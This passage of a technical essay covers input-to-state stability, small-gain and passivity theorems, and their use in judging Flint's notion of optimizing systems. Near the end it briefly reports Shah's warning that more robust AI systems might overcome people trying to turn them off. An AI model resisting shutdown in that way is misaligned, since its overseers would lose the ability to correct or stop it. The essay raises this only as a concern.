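His robustness gains are 2r³/3 for the effect of y on x and (4r/3)^(1/3) for the effect of x on y. An error of 10 in y can push x to 667, which in turn can push y only to 9.6. The round trip from x to y and back reduces an error of any size to 8/9 of its original value, so the pair is globally asymptotically stable. Linear gains could not show this, because the ratio of response to disturbance grows without bound as y grows in the first equation and as x approaches zero in the second.

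Grüne's version also limits the overshoot. At all times, |x| is at most the larger of |x(0)| and 2|y(0)|³/3, and |y| is at most the larger of |y(0)| and (4|x(0)|/3)^(1/3). The errors shrink exponentially far from the target, but near it the cubic regulator slows the decay of both.

#### When bounds add

The rough condition γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s needs a correction if disturbances add up. Consider two identical regulators, each with gain γ with respect to the other, that start on target under outside disturbances of at most D. Let s be the largest error that either one reaches. If only the stronger influence counts at any time, then s is at most the larger of γ(s) and D. Since γ(s) is less than s, it follows that s ≤ D. If the influences add, we know only that s ≤ γ(s) + D, or

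s − γ(s) ≤ D.

This limits s for every D only if the gap s − γ(s) grows without limit. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, show what can go wrong otherwise. With absolute values added so that it also covers negative states, their example is

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂(1 − e^(−|x₂|)) + d,
x₂' = −x₂ + x₁(1 − e^(−|x₁|)) + d.

Both gains are γ(s) = s(1 − e^(−s)), which is less than s for all s > 0, so without a disturbance each trip around the loop shrinks every error. But the difference between s and γ(s) is se^(−s), which approaches zero as s grows. A constant disturbance of ce^(−c) can therefore hold both states at c. This disturbance is 0.00045 for c = 10 and 0.00000004 for c = 20. The pair is not ISS because, above c = 1, larger errors need smaller disturbances to sustain them.

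Jiang and colleagues avoid this by requiring a margin. For some class K-infinity function ρ, enlarging each gain from γ(s) to γ(s) + ρ(γ(s)) must still give at most s after a full trip around the loop. For linear gains with slopes a and b, this adds nothing to the condition ab < 1, because we can always enlarge a and b slightly and keep their product below 1.

Their theorem also covers loops that meet the condition only for some error sizes. If the condition holds only for errors above a certain size, the loop is practically ISS, so large errors shrink but small ones may persist. If it holds only for errors below a certain size, stability is local.

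#### Choosing a gain by design

When the condition fails, a designer may be able to restore it by changing one of the regulators. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a class of systems, feedback can give a chosen output almost any desired gain function, at least outside a small neighbourhood of the target. In the unstable pair with a = 2 and b = 1, strengthening the correction on x from 1 to 4 gives x' = −4x + 2y + d₁. The gain from y to x falls from 2 to 0.5, so an error passed around the loop returns at half its size, and the lasting errors are at most 1.5 in x and 2.5 in y.

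Strengthening the correction on x further brings the error in x as close to zero as we like, but the error in y never falls below 1 because d₂ acts on y directly.

### Networks

With many regulators, the gains form a table Γ, in which γᵢⱼ describes how strongly regulator j disturbs regulator i. For linear gains, Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that the network is ISS if the *spectral radius* of Γ, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The lasting errors are then at most

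(I + Γ + Γ² + …)D,

where D lists the errors that outside disturbances alone would cause. Each further power of Γ adds the effect of one more step through the network. For two regulators, the spectral radius is √(ab), and the formula again gives 6 and 10.

Nonlinear gains have no spectral radius, so the result assumes a condition that is equivalent in the linear case. If we feed any list of error levels, not all zero, through the gains, at least one regulator must get back less than its own level, so the network cannot sustain those errors on its own. Where influences add, the condition again needs a margin. The proof first bounds all errors and then takes the halfway point as a new starting time, which leaves only the recent influences in the bound. This gives the network an asymptotic gain, which together with stability in the absence of disturbances implies ISS.

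If only the strongest influence on each regulator counts, one can check the network loop by loop. *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional control systems* states this as the *cyclic condition*, which requires the composition of the gains along every closed path to map every positive number to a smaller one. A chain has no closed paths, so it always satisfies the condition.

Checking loops separately is not enough when influences add. Suppose that three regulators each obey

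x' = −x + 0.6(u + v),

where u and v are the errors of the other two. A trip between two of them returns 0.36 of an error, and a trip through all three returns 0.216. Every loop passes easily. But if all three errors are equal, each regulator receives 1.2 times its own error from the others, and the errors grow at rate 0.2. Any two of these regulators would be stable without the third. Even with couplings of only 0.1, a fully connected group of this kind is stable with up to ten members and diverges with twelve.

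Ordinary heat exchange between rooms cannot cause this. If a room exchanges heat with its neighbours at a total rate of C per degree, the exchange also raises the room's own correction from k to k + C. The gains from its neighbours then sum to C/(k + C), which is less than 1. No room's lasting error exceeds the D/k of a single room, whatever the number of rooms or the floor plan. If only one of two adjoining rooms has a draught, heat from the other helps keep it warm.

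#### Error levels and a common Lyapunov function

Dashkovskiy and colleagues also construct a Lyapunov function for networks with linear gains. They choose a positive level sᵢ for each regulator so that the influences it would receive if all the others were at their levels sum to less than sᵢ. If Vᵢ is the Lyapunov function of regulator i, the largest of the ratios Vᵢ/sᵢ is a Lyapunov function for the network.

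For the pair with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, we can choose levels of 6 and 10, since 0.5 × 10 is less than 6 and 1.5 × 6 is less than 10. The level set is then the rectangle with |x| ≤ 6 and |y| ≤ 10. The state cannot leave it because x' is at most −6 + 5 + 1 = 0 where x = 6, and y' is at most −10 + 9 + 1 = 0 where y = 10.

#### Infinite networks

A network can lose stability as it grows, so a guarantee for five hundred regulators may not hold for five thousand. Mironchenko therefore suggests studying infinite networks as a cautious model of very large ones. He presents a theorem, proved with Kawan and Zamani in 2023, that uses error levels in the same way. The same safety margin must apply to every regulator, and the levels must neither grow without limit nor shrink to zero across the network.

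The line of cars shows why the levels need limits. Each car's level must be at least 10% higher than that of the car ahead, so in an infinite line the levels grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and its conclusion would be false, because a disturbance of any size at the front causes unlimited deviations further back. The cyclic condition doesn't rule out this case, since the line contains no loops. An infinite building of heated rooms, by contrast, meets the requirements with the same level for every room if C has an upper limit.

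*A Spectral-based ISS small-gain theorem for boundary control systems with infinite couplings* (2026) extends the spectral form of the small-gain condition to systems that influence one another through their boundaries. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) applies small-gain reasoning to safety limits instead of targets. It bounds how far disturbances can push a network past its limits, for example when moving agents must keep their distance from obstacles and from one another.

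### Incompatible targets

These theorems assume that all the regulators can be on target at the same time. Suppose instead that a heater tries to hold a room at 22 °C while an air conditioner tries to hold it at 20 °C:

x' = −K₁(x − 22) − K₂(x − 20),

where x is now the temperature itself. If K₁ = K₂, the room settles at 21 °C, with each machine working against the other. Doubling both strengths leaves the temperature unchanged and doubles the wasted effort. If only the heater becomes four times as strong, the room settles at 21.6 °C. The room is perfectly stable throughout, so a stability analysis would raise no objection, although neither regulator ever reaches its target.

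Integral action makes the conflict worse. Each machine keeps increasing its output until its own error is gone, but the two errors can never both be zero. With equal settings, the temperature stays near 21 °C while both outputs rise steadily, so a thermometer does not reveal the conflict until one machine reaches its limit. If that machine is the heater, the air conditioner brings the room down to 20 °C.

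### Regulators that adapt to each other

A small-gain theorem also needs gains that hold for all time. If regulators change how strongly they respond to each other, errors can grow even when the round-trip gain stays below 1 at every moment. In the two-regulator example, let a = 10 and b = 0 for one unit of time, then a = 0 and b = 10 for the next, and so on. One link is always cut, so the product ab is always zero. Yet the errors grow almost 14-fold every two units of time, because each regulator in turn amplifies the error it receives from the other. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because it uses the largest value of each gain, and the product of those values is 100.

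One remedy is to treat whatever the regulators adjust as part of the state. The two-regulator equations describe a simple case. If one player chooses x to minimize (x − ay)²/2, another chooses y to minimize (y − bx)²/2, and each moves down the gradient of its own cost, then x' = −x + ay and y' = −y + bx. The point x = y = 0 is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. With a = 2 and b = 1 it is the only equilibrium, but the players move away from it.

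In *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS*, Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025) prove convergence in a harder setting, where the players' choices act through a physical system that takes time to respond. Their theorem covers *potential games*, in which a single function captures every player's incentives, and the players reach the equilibrium within a time limit that doesn't depend on where they start. They also study a single optimizer that steers a physical system towards a moving optimum. This result requires the cost function to be curved enough relative to how strongly the system reacts, and the lasting error depends on how fast the optimum moves.

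In both cases, the optimizers follow fixed rules. The theorem does not cover a player that learns to predict its opponent and changes its rule accordingly, unless the analysis includes the learning process. Small-gain theory can then still apply, but it requires a bound on how strongly each learner responds to the other, and this bound must hold for every behavior they might learn.

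## Damped passive systems

The loop with couplings of 2 and −1 is stable even though its round-trip gain is 2, because the returning response opposes the original error. Passivity theory accounts for such signs by modeling a system as storing energy and exchanging it with its surroundings. The theory began with electrical circuits and covers many physical systems that settle at a target without a controller.

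### Stored and supplied energy

A system with input u and output y is *passive* if some function V of its state is never negative and satisfies

V' ≤ u · y

for every state and input. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, calls V the *storage function*. In a mechanical system u can be a force and y the velocity at the point where it acts, and in a circuit they can be a voltage and a current. In both cases u · y is the power supplied from outside. Integrating the inequality shows that the stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied. Passive systems can store and consume energy, as *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) notes, but they cannot produce it.

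A system is *strictly* passive if it also dissipates energy at every state other than the target, so that V' ≤ u · y − ψ(x) for some function ψ that is positive at all those states. Schuster points out that strict passivity and ISS do not imply each other, although this inequality closely resembles the ISS-Lyapunov inequality, with u · y in place of σ(|u|).

A strictly passive system need not be ISS, because u · y can grow with the state. For x' = −arctan x + u with output y = x, the function V = x²/2 gives V' = ux − x arctan x, so the system is strictly passive, yet a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity. An ISS system need not be passive either, because passivity depends on the choice of output and ISS does not. The proportionally heated room is ISS, but it is not passive with the output −x. Under a constant positive disturbance, the product of input and output settles at a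 negative value, so passivity would require V to keep decreasing until it fell below zero, which a storage function cannot do.

### A mass on a damped spring

Let a mass m hang on a spring of stiffness k with a damper of strength c, and let u be an outside force. With x for the displacement and v for the velocity,

x' = v, mv' = −kx − cv + u.

The natural storage function is the mechanical energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx². In its derivative the terms ±kxv cancel, because the spring and the mass only pass that energy back and forth. This leaves

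E' = uv − cv².

The mass is therefore passive with its velocity as output. But E is not an ISS-Lyapunov function, which must decrease at every state where the error is large compared with the disturbance. The damping term depends only on the velocity, and at the end of a swing v = 0, so E' = 0 however far the mass is from its target.

The usual repair is to add a small multiple of the product xv. At the end of a swing the spring is accelerating the mass back towards the target, so xv is falling at exactly the moment when E is not. With V = E + εmxv,

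V' = −(c − εm)v² − εcxv − εkx² + u(v + εx).

The missing position term, −εkx², is now present. Including it slightly reduces the velocity damping and adds a mixed term, but if ε is positive and small enough, V is still positive away from the target and the sum of the first three terms is still negative there.

With m = c = k = 1 and ε = ½, these terms happen to add up to −V:

V' = −V + u(v + ½x).

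Since V = ½(v + ½x)² + ⅜x², we have |v + ½x| ≤ √(2V). Young's inequality then gives V' ≤ −½V + u², which proves ISS.

For |u| ≤ D, the same estimate shows that V falls whenever it exceeds 2D², so the lasting displacement is at most 2.31D. A constant force u displaces the mass by u/k, where the spring balances the force. At the maximum force, this displacement is D. The true worst case is 1.39D, which occurs when the force reverses in step with the swings. The bound is therefore about 1.7 times too large, but proving it does not require solving the equation.

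In *Strict Lyapunov function for the one-dimensional linear wave equation*, Coron (2026) uses *strictification* to mean turning a Lyapunov function that never increases into one that always decreases. Coron does this for a wave equation with damping in only part of the domain, which makes the extra terms this requires considerably harder to find.

### Springs and dampers that give way

A passive system with damping is not necessarily ISS. A simple counterexample is the same mass without its spring. Under a constant nonzero force u, its velocity settles at u/c and its position drifts without limit. A boat on a still lake behaves this way in a light breeze. Its velocity obeys the heated room's equation and stays bounded, but nothing pulls the boat back.

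For springs that are not linear, we can use a cross term from Isneri, Santiago and da Silva (2025), in *Asymptotic behavior for a class of damped second-order gradient systems*. Let m = 1, let r(x) be the restoring force, and let W(x) be the energy stored in the spring, so that W' = r. Their function is

V = ½v² + 2W(x) + ½(v + cx)².

They study the system without an outside force. Adding one to their calculation gives

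V' = −cv² + 2uv − cx(r(x) − u).

The first two terms sum to at most −½cv² + 2u²/c. The last term is negative wherever the spring pulls towards the target more strongly than the outside force pushes away from it. If the spring's pull grows without limit in both directions, this happens at all sufficiently large displacements for any u, and the mass is ISS.

If the restoring force levels off, the argument covers only disturbance forces below its limit, and the mass is small-disturbance ISS. With r(x) = arctan x, the limit is about 1.57, as for the arctan system without inertia. Under any larger constant force, the mass's displacement grows without bound.

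A weak damper is harder to notice because it can pass every test with a constant force. Suppose m = k = 1 and the damper's force equals the speed up to 1 and then stays at 1. A constant force of 2 displaces the mass by 2, as with any other damper. But if the force switches between +2 and −2 so that it always points in the direction of motion, it does work of 2 per unit of distance, while the damper removes at most 1 unit of energy over the same distance. By the energy balance, each swing reaches at least 2 farther from the target than the one before, so the motion grows without limit.

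This damper nevertheless meets the conditions of a standard stabilization theorem. Schuster states that the feedback u = −φ(y), for any smooth enough φ with the same sign as y, makes a passive system globally asymptotically stable under two conditions. The storage function must be positive away from the target and unbounded at infinity, and, without input, the output can stay at zero only if the system is at rest at the target. The theorem does not specify how large φ must become, so it cannot guarantee ISS.

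*Input-to-state stability of second-order port-Hamiltonian systems* (Elghazi, Jacob and Prieur, 2026) puts conditions on both the restoring force and the damping force. One example is a flexible beam, clamped at one end and attached at the other to a nonlinear spring and damper. The spring's stored energy must grow at least like the square of its displacement and not exceed a fixed multiple of displacement times force. The damping force must lie between two fixed multiples of the speed. These conditions exclude all the failures above, but they are stricter than necessary for a single mass. A restoring force that grows like the square root of the displacement is enough for the single mass but does not meet them.

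Their final bound contains the squared disturbance accumulated since the start, so it keeps growing as long as the disturbance lasts. A step in their proof is more useful for persistent disturbances. It shows that after a fixed time T, the energy is at most b times its earlier value, with b < 1, plus C times the squared disturbance accumulated during that time. If the disturbance never exceeds D, summing the geometric series bounds the energy at the end of each period by CTD²/(1 − b) plus a contribution from the initial energy that decays to zero.

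### A robot arm that can resonate

Motors can imitate the spring and damper. *Proportional-derivative* (PD) control, a standard method for robots, does this by applying one force proportional to the position error and another proportional to the velocity. Sontag describes an example that Angeli, Sontag and Wang published in 2000, in which an arm turns through an angle θ while a hand of mass m slides along it at distance r from the pivot. When the reference angle and distance are constant, PD control brings θ and r to them.

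With moving references, the arm satisfies an energy estimate like that of the mass,

V' ≤ −c₁|q'|² + c₂|u|²,

where q' contains the two velocities and u the two reference signals, scaled by the controller's stiffness. Again nothing in the estimate limits the position. Angeli and colleagues proved that bounded reference signals can nevertheless produce a "nonlinear resonance" in which the motion grows without bound, so the arm is not ISS.

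The equation for the hand shows where the restoring force can go missing:

mr'' = mrθ'² − k(r − r_d) − cr',

where r_d is the reference distance. The first term is the centrifugal force. It grows in proportion to r, just as the controller's pull does, and when θ'² = k/m the two cancel at every distance. What remains is a damped mass without a spring. For a hand of 1 kg and a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, this happens when the arm turns at 2 radians per second, or about one turn every three seconds. At higher speeds the hand accelerates outwards. The arm cannot keep turning in one direction, because the controller on θ pulls back harder with every turn, so a destabilizing reference has to work with the arm's swings.

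The arm is still integral ISS, by a theorem from the same 2000 paper. A system is integral ISS if and only if it meets two conditions for some output. The first is an energy estimate with dissipation in that output, as the estimate above has in the velocities. The second is that the state converges to the target whenever the input and output are both zero at all times. The arm meets the second condition because, if it stays motionless with both references at zero, it must already be on target. Otherwise the controller would move it.

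ISS needs a stronger version of the second condition. *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems* proves that the same kind of energy estimate implies ISS if the system is input/output-to-state stable, meaning that the sizes of the input and the output eventually limit the size of the state. The boat fails this condition because it can rest anywhere on the lake. The saturating spring also fails it because, under a force of 2, the velocity stays bounded while the position grows without limit.

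Many robots meet the requirement. In *Arbitrarily small damping allows global output feedback tracking*, Nunes, Hsu and Lizarralde (2008) consider arms whose joints only rotate, so the inertia stays between fixed limits in every posture, whereas a hand that slides outwards can raise the inertia without limit. They prove that PD control of these arms gives ISS with respect to disturbances at the joints, even if the controller measures only positions and estimates the velocities.

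The proof by Nunes and colleagues also adds a cross term, but divides it by √(1 + |e|²), where e is the position error. Without this division, the forces that arise from a robot's rotation would contribute a term proportional to the position error times the squared speed, which could exceed the damping far from the target. With it, that term is at most a constant times the squared speed, which the damping can absorb if the coefficient of the cross term is small enough. Any positive joint friction suffices, though the guaranteed error bound grows as the friction shrinks. They add that the result also holds for drag proportional to the square of the speed, as on an underwater vehicle.

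### Connecting passive systems

Although passivity does not guarantee ISS, it has a great advantage when systems form a loop. Suppose that the output y₁ of one passive system drives a second, and that the second system's output y₂ drives the first with its sign reversed. With outside inputs u₁ and u₂, the sum of the two storage functions satisfies

V' ≤ (u₁ − y₂)y₁ + (u₂ + y₁)y₂ = u₁y₁ + u₂y₂.

The products y₁y₂ cancel because any energy that leaves one system enters the other. The loop is therefore passive, and the calculation involves no gains.

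For example, take

x' = −x − 100y + d₁,
y' = −y + 100x + d₂.

An error can grow by a factor of up to 10,000 in one trip around this loop, so the small-gain theorem does not apply. But the coupling terms cancel in the derivative of V = x² + y², which leaves V' = −2V + 2(xd₁ + yd₂). If both disturbances are at most 1 in magnitude, the combined error √(x² + y²) ends up at no more than 1.41, the same bound as without coupling.

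Schuster contrasts the two theorems in terms of amplitude and phase. A small-gain loop is stable because its parts do not increase amplitudes, and a passive loop because its parts do not reverse signs. A passive loop is therefore stable at any coupling strength, but a delay can destabilize it. The weaker loop with couplings of 2 and −1 stays stable with a total delay of up to about 1.57 time units. A delay of only 0.0002 units destabilizes the loop above, because its strong coupling makes the errors oscillate very fast.

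### A marble in syrup

Put a marble at the bottom of a bowl of thick syrup. If the bowl is a parabola, gravity pulls the marble towards the bottom with a force of about kx, and the syrup resists its motion with a force of cx'. The syrup is thick enough for us to neglect the marble's acceleration, so under an outside force u,

x' = −(k/c)x + u/c.

This is the equation of the proportionally heated room, with k/c as the correction strength. The marble satisfies the same inequality as a room with a proportional thermostat,

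|x(t)| ≤ e^(−kt/c)|x(0)| + D/k,

where D is the largest force. A steady sideways push shifts its resting point by u/k, just as a steady draught shifts the room's temperature. The rim of the bowl limits the force that the marble can withstand, as the heater's maximum power limits the draught that a real room can withstand.

Yet the thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts a heater, while the marble has no sensor and only loses energy. We cannot tell these cases apart from ISS alone, because it is a property of the equation, not of the mechanism behind it. Similarly, Elghazi and colleagues note that the spring and damper at the end of their beam could be part of the structure or a control device added to suppress vibration. If we keep the marble's inertia, we get the equation that Isneri and colleagues call the "heavy-ball method with friction", which describes both a rolling ball and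 an optimizer with momentum. It comes from a method that Polyak introduced in 1964 to speed up iterative algorithms.

Testing for passivity does not help either. Although its heater burns fuel, the heated room is strictly passive with output x and storage function x²/2, because a storage function need not be the physical energy. The room's correction strength of 0.5 per hour combines 0.1 from heat leaking through the walls and 0.4 from the heating. An unheated room that leaked at 0.5 per hour, with surroundings that averaged the set temperature, would have the same ISS bound.

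## Which stability notion fits an optimizing system

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The Ground of Optimization* defines an optimizing system by how the whole system moves, regardless of the mechanism inside it. The definition covers a program that computes a square root and a team building a house, as well as the marble in syrup and the heated room.

### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps this tendency "despite perturbations". The system includes everything involved, so when a house is being built, it includes the builders, their food and tools, the materials and the site. Flint therefore doesn't need to say which part does the optimizing.

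The builders qualify as part of an optimizing system because they put the walls back if someone removes them. A tree qualifies because it keeps growing towards full size after losing a branch, or even its trunk. Billiard balls do not qualify, since moving one of them changes where they come to rest. Neither does a satellite, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap also fails to qualify, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped.

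Flint proposes three measures. *Robustness* is how many dimensions the system can be perturbed along and how large a perturbation it can absorb. *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that the first part acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target.

He considers his concept very close to a dynamical system with attractors. (He also gives a satellite's orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which conflicts with his verdict on satellites. An undamped orbit is more like the swing of a frictionless pendulum, which doesn't return to its original amplitude after a push.) One reviewer of the essay went further and called the clause about perturbations redundant, because the system will still converge as long as a push leaves the state inside the basin of attraction.

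### One push or many

The reviewer is right if a perturbation is a single event, as in most of Flint's examples. His program computes √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², and he overwrites the current estimate with a debugger while the program runs. The next steps correct the new estimate, and the program still prints the same answer. (From −1 the program converges to −√2, and with a step size of 0.01 it diverges when started from 10, so it does not recover from every number, although Flint suggests it does.) Overwriting the estimate is the same as restarting from another point, so asymptotic stability already accounts for the recovery.

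Suppose instead that something pushes on the estimate all the time. In continuous time,

x' = −4x(x² − 2) + d.

With d = 0, every positive start converges to √2. With d constant at −4, the estimate settles at 1 instead of 1.41, and starts below 0.62 end up at −1.62. If d is below about −4.35, no positive equilibrium is left, and even an estimate that starts at exactly √2 ends up negative. The width of the basin at d = 0 does not determine this limit, because multiplying the cost function by ten would raise the limit tenfold and leave that basin unchanged.

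In comments a colleague posted under the essay, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory noted that Flint requires a system to tend towards its target but not to reach it. A system could then qualify even if perturbations forever kept it from arriving. Her example is a billiard table, where every ball would eventually drop into a pocket if there were no friction or energy loss. Friction can therefore be seen as a perturbation that stops the balls short. But if any shortfall is compatible with tending towards a target, the definition excludes very little, so it needs some limit on the shortfall.

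*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* formally defines robustness for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of surroundings if it achieves that property in all of them. The definition leaves out interventions during the run, but the surroundings can contain a delayed disturbance, such as a *glider* (a small moving pattern) that hits the first pattern many steps later. The post also distinguishes *achieving* a property, which requires it to hold for at least one step, from *fixing* it, which requires it to hold from some step onwards.

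This distinction matters when disturbances keep coming. An *eater* is a pattern that destroys incoming gliders and then regains its shape. If well-spaced gliders never stop arriving, the eater regains its shape after each one but never fixes it, because the next glider disrupts it again. A system with an ultimate bound does fix the property of being near its target, because it eventually gets near and stays there.

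### The price of a disturbance

In a reply to the essay, Rohin Shah proposed a way to measure how well an object performs a task. The object solves the task if adding it to an environment produces an optimizing system for the desired target. Its performance depends on how quickly that system reaches the target and how robust it is to perturbations.

ISS has a function for each part of this measure. β bounds how long the starting error lasts, and γ bounds the lasting error a disturbance can cause. They do not combine into a single score, because a system can return to its target quickly and still be pushed far from it by a persistent disturbance. Neither Flint's essay nor Shah's reply mentions ISS, so applying it to optimizing systems is an extrapolation from control theory.

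Flint's builders show why the second function is useful. Suppose one team completes 10% of the remaining work each day, and another completes a fixed 1.5% of the house each day until nothing remains. Without interference, the fixed-rate team finishes in 67 days, when the proportional team has less than 0.1% left. The table shows how much of the house is unfinished each morning in the long run if a visitor undoes some of the work every night.

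| Undone each night | Proportional team | Fixed-rate team |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the house | 10% | 1% |
| 2% of the house | 20% | 100% |

Either team would recover from any single night's damage. The fixed-rate team does much better under the smaller nightly disturbance, but under the larger one it makes no lasting progress, and even a finished house would be gone after 200 days. Watching the two teams work undisturbed would not reveal how they respond to nightly damage.

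ISS also excludes systems like Teel and Hespanha's. Their system converges exponentially from every starting point when undisturbed, but a small, fading disturbance can drive it to infinity. A definition based only on the undisturbed basin of attraction would class it among the best optimizers.

Control engineers already use ISS to describe imperfect regulators. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) uses it because a controller's model is rarely exact, and treats the model's error as part of the disturbance. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) does the same with the mistakes of a language model that sets a controller's parameters. If the ideal loop is ISS and the mistakes stay below a limit, the loop's lasting error stays bounded. The survey calls this error proportional to the limit on the mistakes, but that requires a linear gain. With a cubic correction, making the mistakes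 a thousand times smaller may make the lasting error only ten times smaller.

### Where the two notions agree

ISS differs less from asymptotic stability than these examples suggest. Near a target, asymptotic stability with smooth dynamics implies local ISS, and the argument extends to any closed and bounded set of initial states inside the basin. The undisturbed system has a Lyapunov function V that grows without bound towards the basin's boundary, so some sublevel set of V contains all these initial states. On the boundary of that sublevel set, V decreases at some minimum rate. A disturbance too weak to cancel this decrease cannot push the state out of the set, so the argument used near the target gives an ISS bound for all these initial states.

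ISS adds the requirement that the permitted disturbance must not shrink as the range of starts grows. It does shrink for the update with the fading correction and for Teel and Hespanha's system, roughly in inverse proportion to the largest starting error. A physical system's starting error is always finite, so in practice these systems still tolerate some disturbance, but the amount can be too small for them to be useful.

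We can also state ISS exactly in terms of convergence. If the disturbance never exceeds D, an ISS system converges uniformly to a larger target, the ball of radius γ(D). This means it comes within any chosen margin of the ball in a time that depends only on the margin and the starting error. Conversely, if for each D the disturbed system converges uniformly to some bounded set, and these sets shrink to the target as D goes to zero, then their radii give an asymptotic gain. By Sontag and Wang's 1996 theorem, this gain and stability without disturbances together imply ISS.

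Flint could thus allow for lasting disturbances without a new notion by counting a house as on target when it is at least 80% complete. That threshold would work for the proportional team if the visitor undoes 2% a night, but not if he undoes 3%. Each enlarged target set is based on a particular D, and the gain specifies how the set must grow with D.

Full ISS is too strict in some respects. It excludes an on-off thermostat with respect to its set temperature, because some error remains even without a disturbance. It also excludes systems whose correction levels off, as a motor's eventually does. And it requires convergence from every starting state, whereas Flint points out that every real basin has a rim, beyond which the system "dies". A more realistic requirement is practical ISS, restricted to a stated region of starting states and to disturbances up to a stated limit. Its bound includes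 a constant for the error that remains without disturbance. The disturbance limit must be low enough that no permitted disturbance can carry the state over the rim. This claim is weaker than ISS, but it gives an engineer more information than the bare statement that a system is ISS.

### Marbles and pendulums

A marble in a bowl also satisfies such a bound. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls this the *equilibrium problem*. He criticizes theories that identify goal-directed systems by their *plasticity* and *persistence*. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal from many starting points, and persistent if restoring forces eventually balance whatever forces deflect it. ISS quantifies both properties, so it has the same problem.

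The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to keep simple systems like pendulums from counting as goal-directed by requiring independent variables, and Bedau answers different versions of this requirement with modified pendulums. If two independent variables must govern the behaviour, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature qualifies. If two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a magnet under its steel bob qualifies. Nagel later required that the balance of forces come from the system's own structure. A steam engine's governor meets this condition because disconnecting it stops it from regulating the speed, but a marble in a bowl also meets it, because shattering the bowl stops it from returning the marble. Bedau blames such failures on the attempt to define goal-directedness without reference to value.

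Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes it a stronger one. The wiki page *Defining optimization*, which says the field has no accepted formal definition, also accepts attractors as optimizers but calls them boring. Bedau rejects calling systems goal-directed just because they restore an equilibrium, since the label would then fit nearly every such process and wouldn't distinguish between them.

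That objection is weaker against a notion that comes in degrees. Two systems can both qualify and still differ a thousandfold in how firmly they hold their targets. Comparing a room's gain with the heating on and off shows how much the heating contributes. Flint also does not equate optimizing systems with goal-directed agents. A tree is an optimizing system but, in his view, not a goal-directed agent.

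Another way to exclude the marble is to consider energy. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium. A marble at the bottom of a bowl would not qualify because it needs no energy to stay there, whereas the heated room needs fuel. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies moving patterns in Lenia, an artificial-life simulation, and warns that an energy requirement could exclude systems with rich behaviour but an unusual relationship to energy. It leaves open whether basin geometry alone could be a general measure of goal-directedness.

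*A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes goal-directedness from returning to an attractor, which a system can do without anticipating anything. In its account, the most basic goal is to remain viable, a goal that an organization generates for itself. An ISS bound cannot establish that a system has such a goal. Even an internal model that cancels predictable disturbances shows up in the bound only if the analyst chooses the disturbance with that model in mind.

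### Who chooses the disturbance

The Johns Hopkins engineer also showed that what counts as an optimizing system, and what counts as a perturbation, depends on the target and on where the system's boundary is drawn. A satellite with corrective thrusters is an optimizing system if the target is a particular orbit, with atmospheric drag as a perturbation. If the target is instead "a scorched pile of junk" on the Earth's surface, drag is part of the optimizing system and the thrusters are the perturbation.

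*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this holds generally. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as having that goal, so an observer needs some further commitment to call a goal meaningful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. *draft the optimization toolbox*, an unfinished essay, doubts that robustness has a single intuitive measure, partly because a particle's position and momentum have different units.

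An analyst who uses ISS still makes these choices, but has to state them. Once we have chosen the room, the disturbance and the distance, the claim that a draught of up to 1 °C per hour causes a lasting error of at most 2 °C is either true or false. Similarly, an engineer who rates a bridge chooses which load to consider, but whether the bridge can carry that load doesn't depend on the engineer's opinion.

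A gain also avoids a problem with Flint's definition. As a commenter pointed out, one can make a system appear to be a stronger optimizer by adding any number of dummy variables that it resets to zero at every step, since these enlarge the basin relative to the target. They don't change the lasting error, and so don't change the gain, provided that no disturbance acts on them.

### Damage to the regulator

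Flint's self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone overwrites critical parts of its memory. An additive disturbance represents the first kind of interference much better than the second. Suppose the room's temperature obeys

x' = −(0.1 + K)x + d,

where K is the strength of the heating. Cutting the heater's power changes K from 0.4 to 0, which alters the response to every later draught. We can include K in the state, but if nothing ever repairs the heater, K' = 0 and the working heater is not part of any asymptotically stable target.

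Now suppose that a technician keeps repairing the heater while it wears out:

K' = r(0.4 − K) − m,

where r is the speed of repair and m the rate of wear. K settles at 0.4 − m/r, as long as this is positive. If wear costs the heater half its strength, a constant draught of 1 °C per hour leaves an error of 3.3 °C instead of 2 °C. If the repairs cannot keep K above zero, the error is 10 °C. The extended system can therefore have a useful bound, but only because it contains a second regulator that looks after the first.

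Flint considers a tree more robust than any machine, partly because it repairs itself. He would like AI systems to have a core that similarly returns to a stable configuration after damage. Shah warns that as AI systems become more robust, the perturbations they can overcome might include people trying to turn them off.

### Tasks that end and targets that change

ISS describes how a system maintains a state, but many optimization processes finish. Once Flint's program has printed √2, later changes to its estimate no longer matter. The ISS bound still limits the error at the moment of printing, so it can cover a task with a deadline. It is less suited to another commenter's example, a program that differentiates a cost function and solves algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. That program does not approach a target gradually, and Flint's definition does not fit it naturally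 either.

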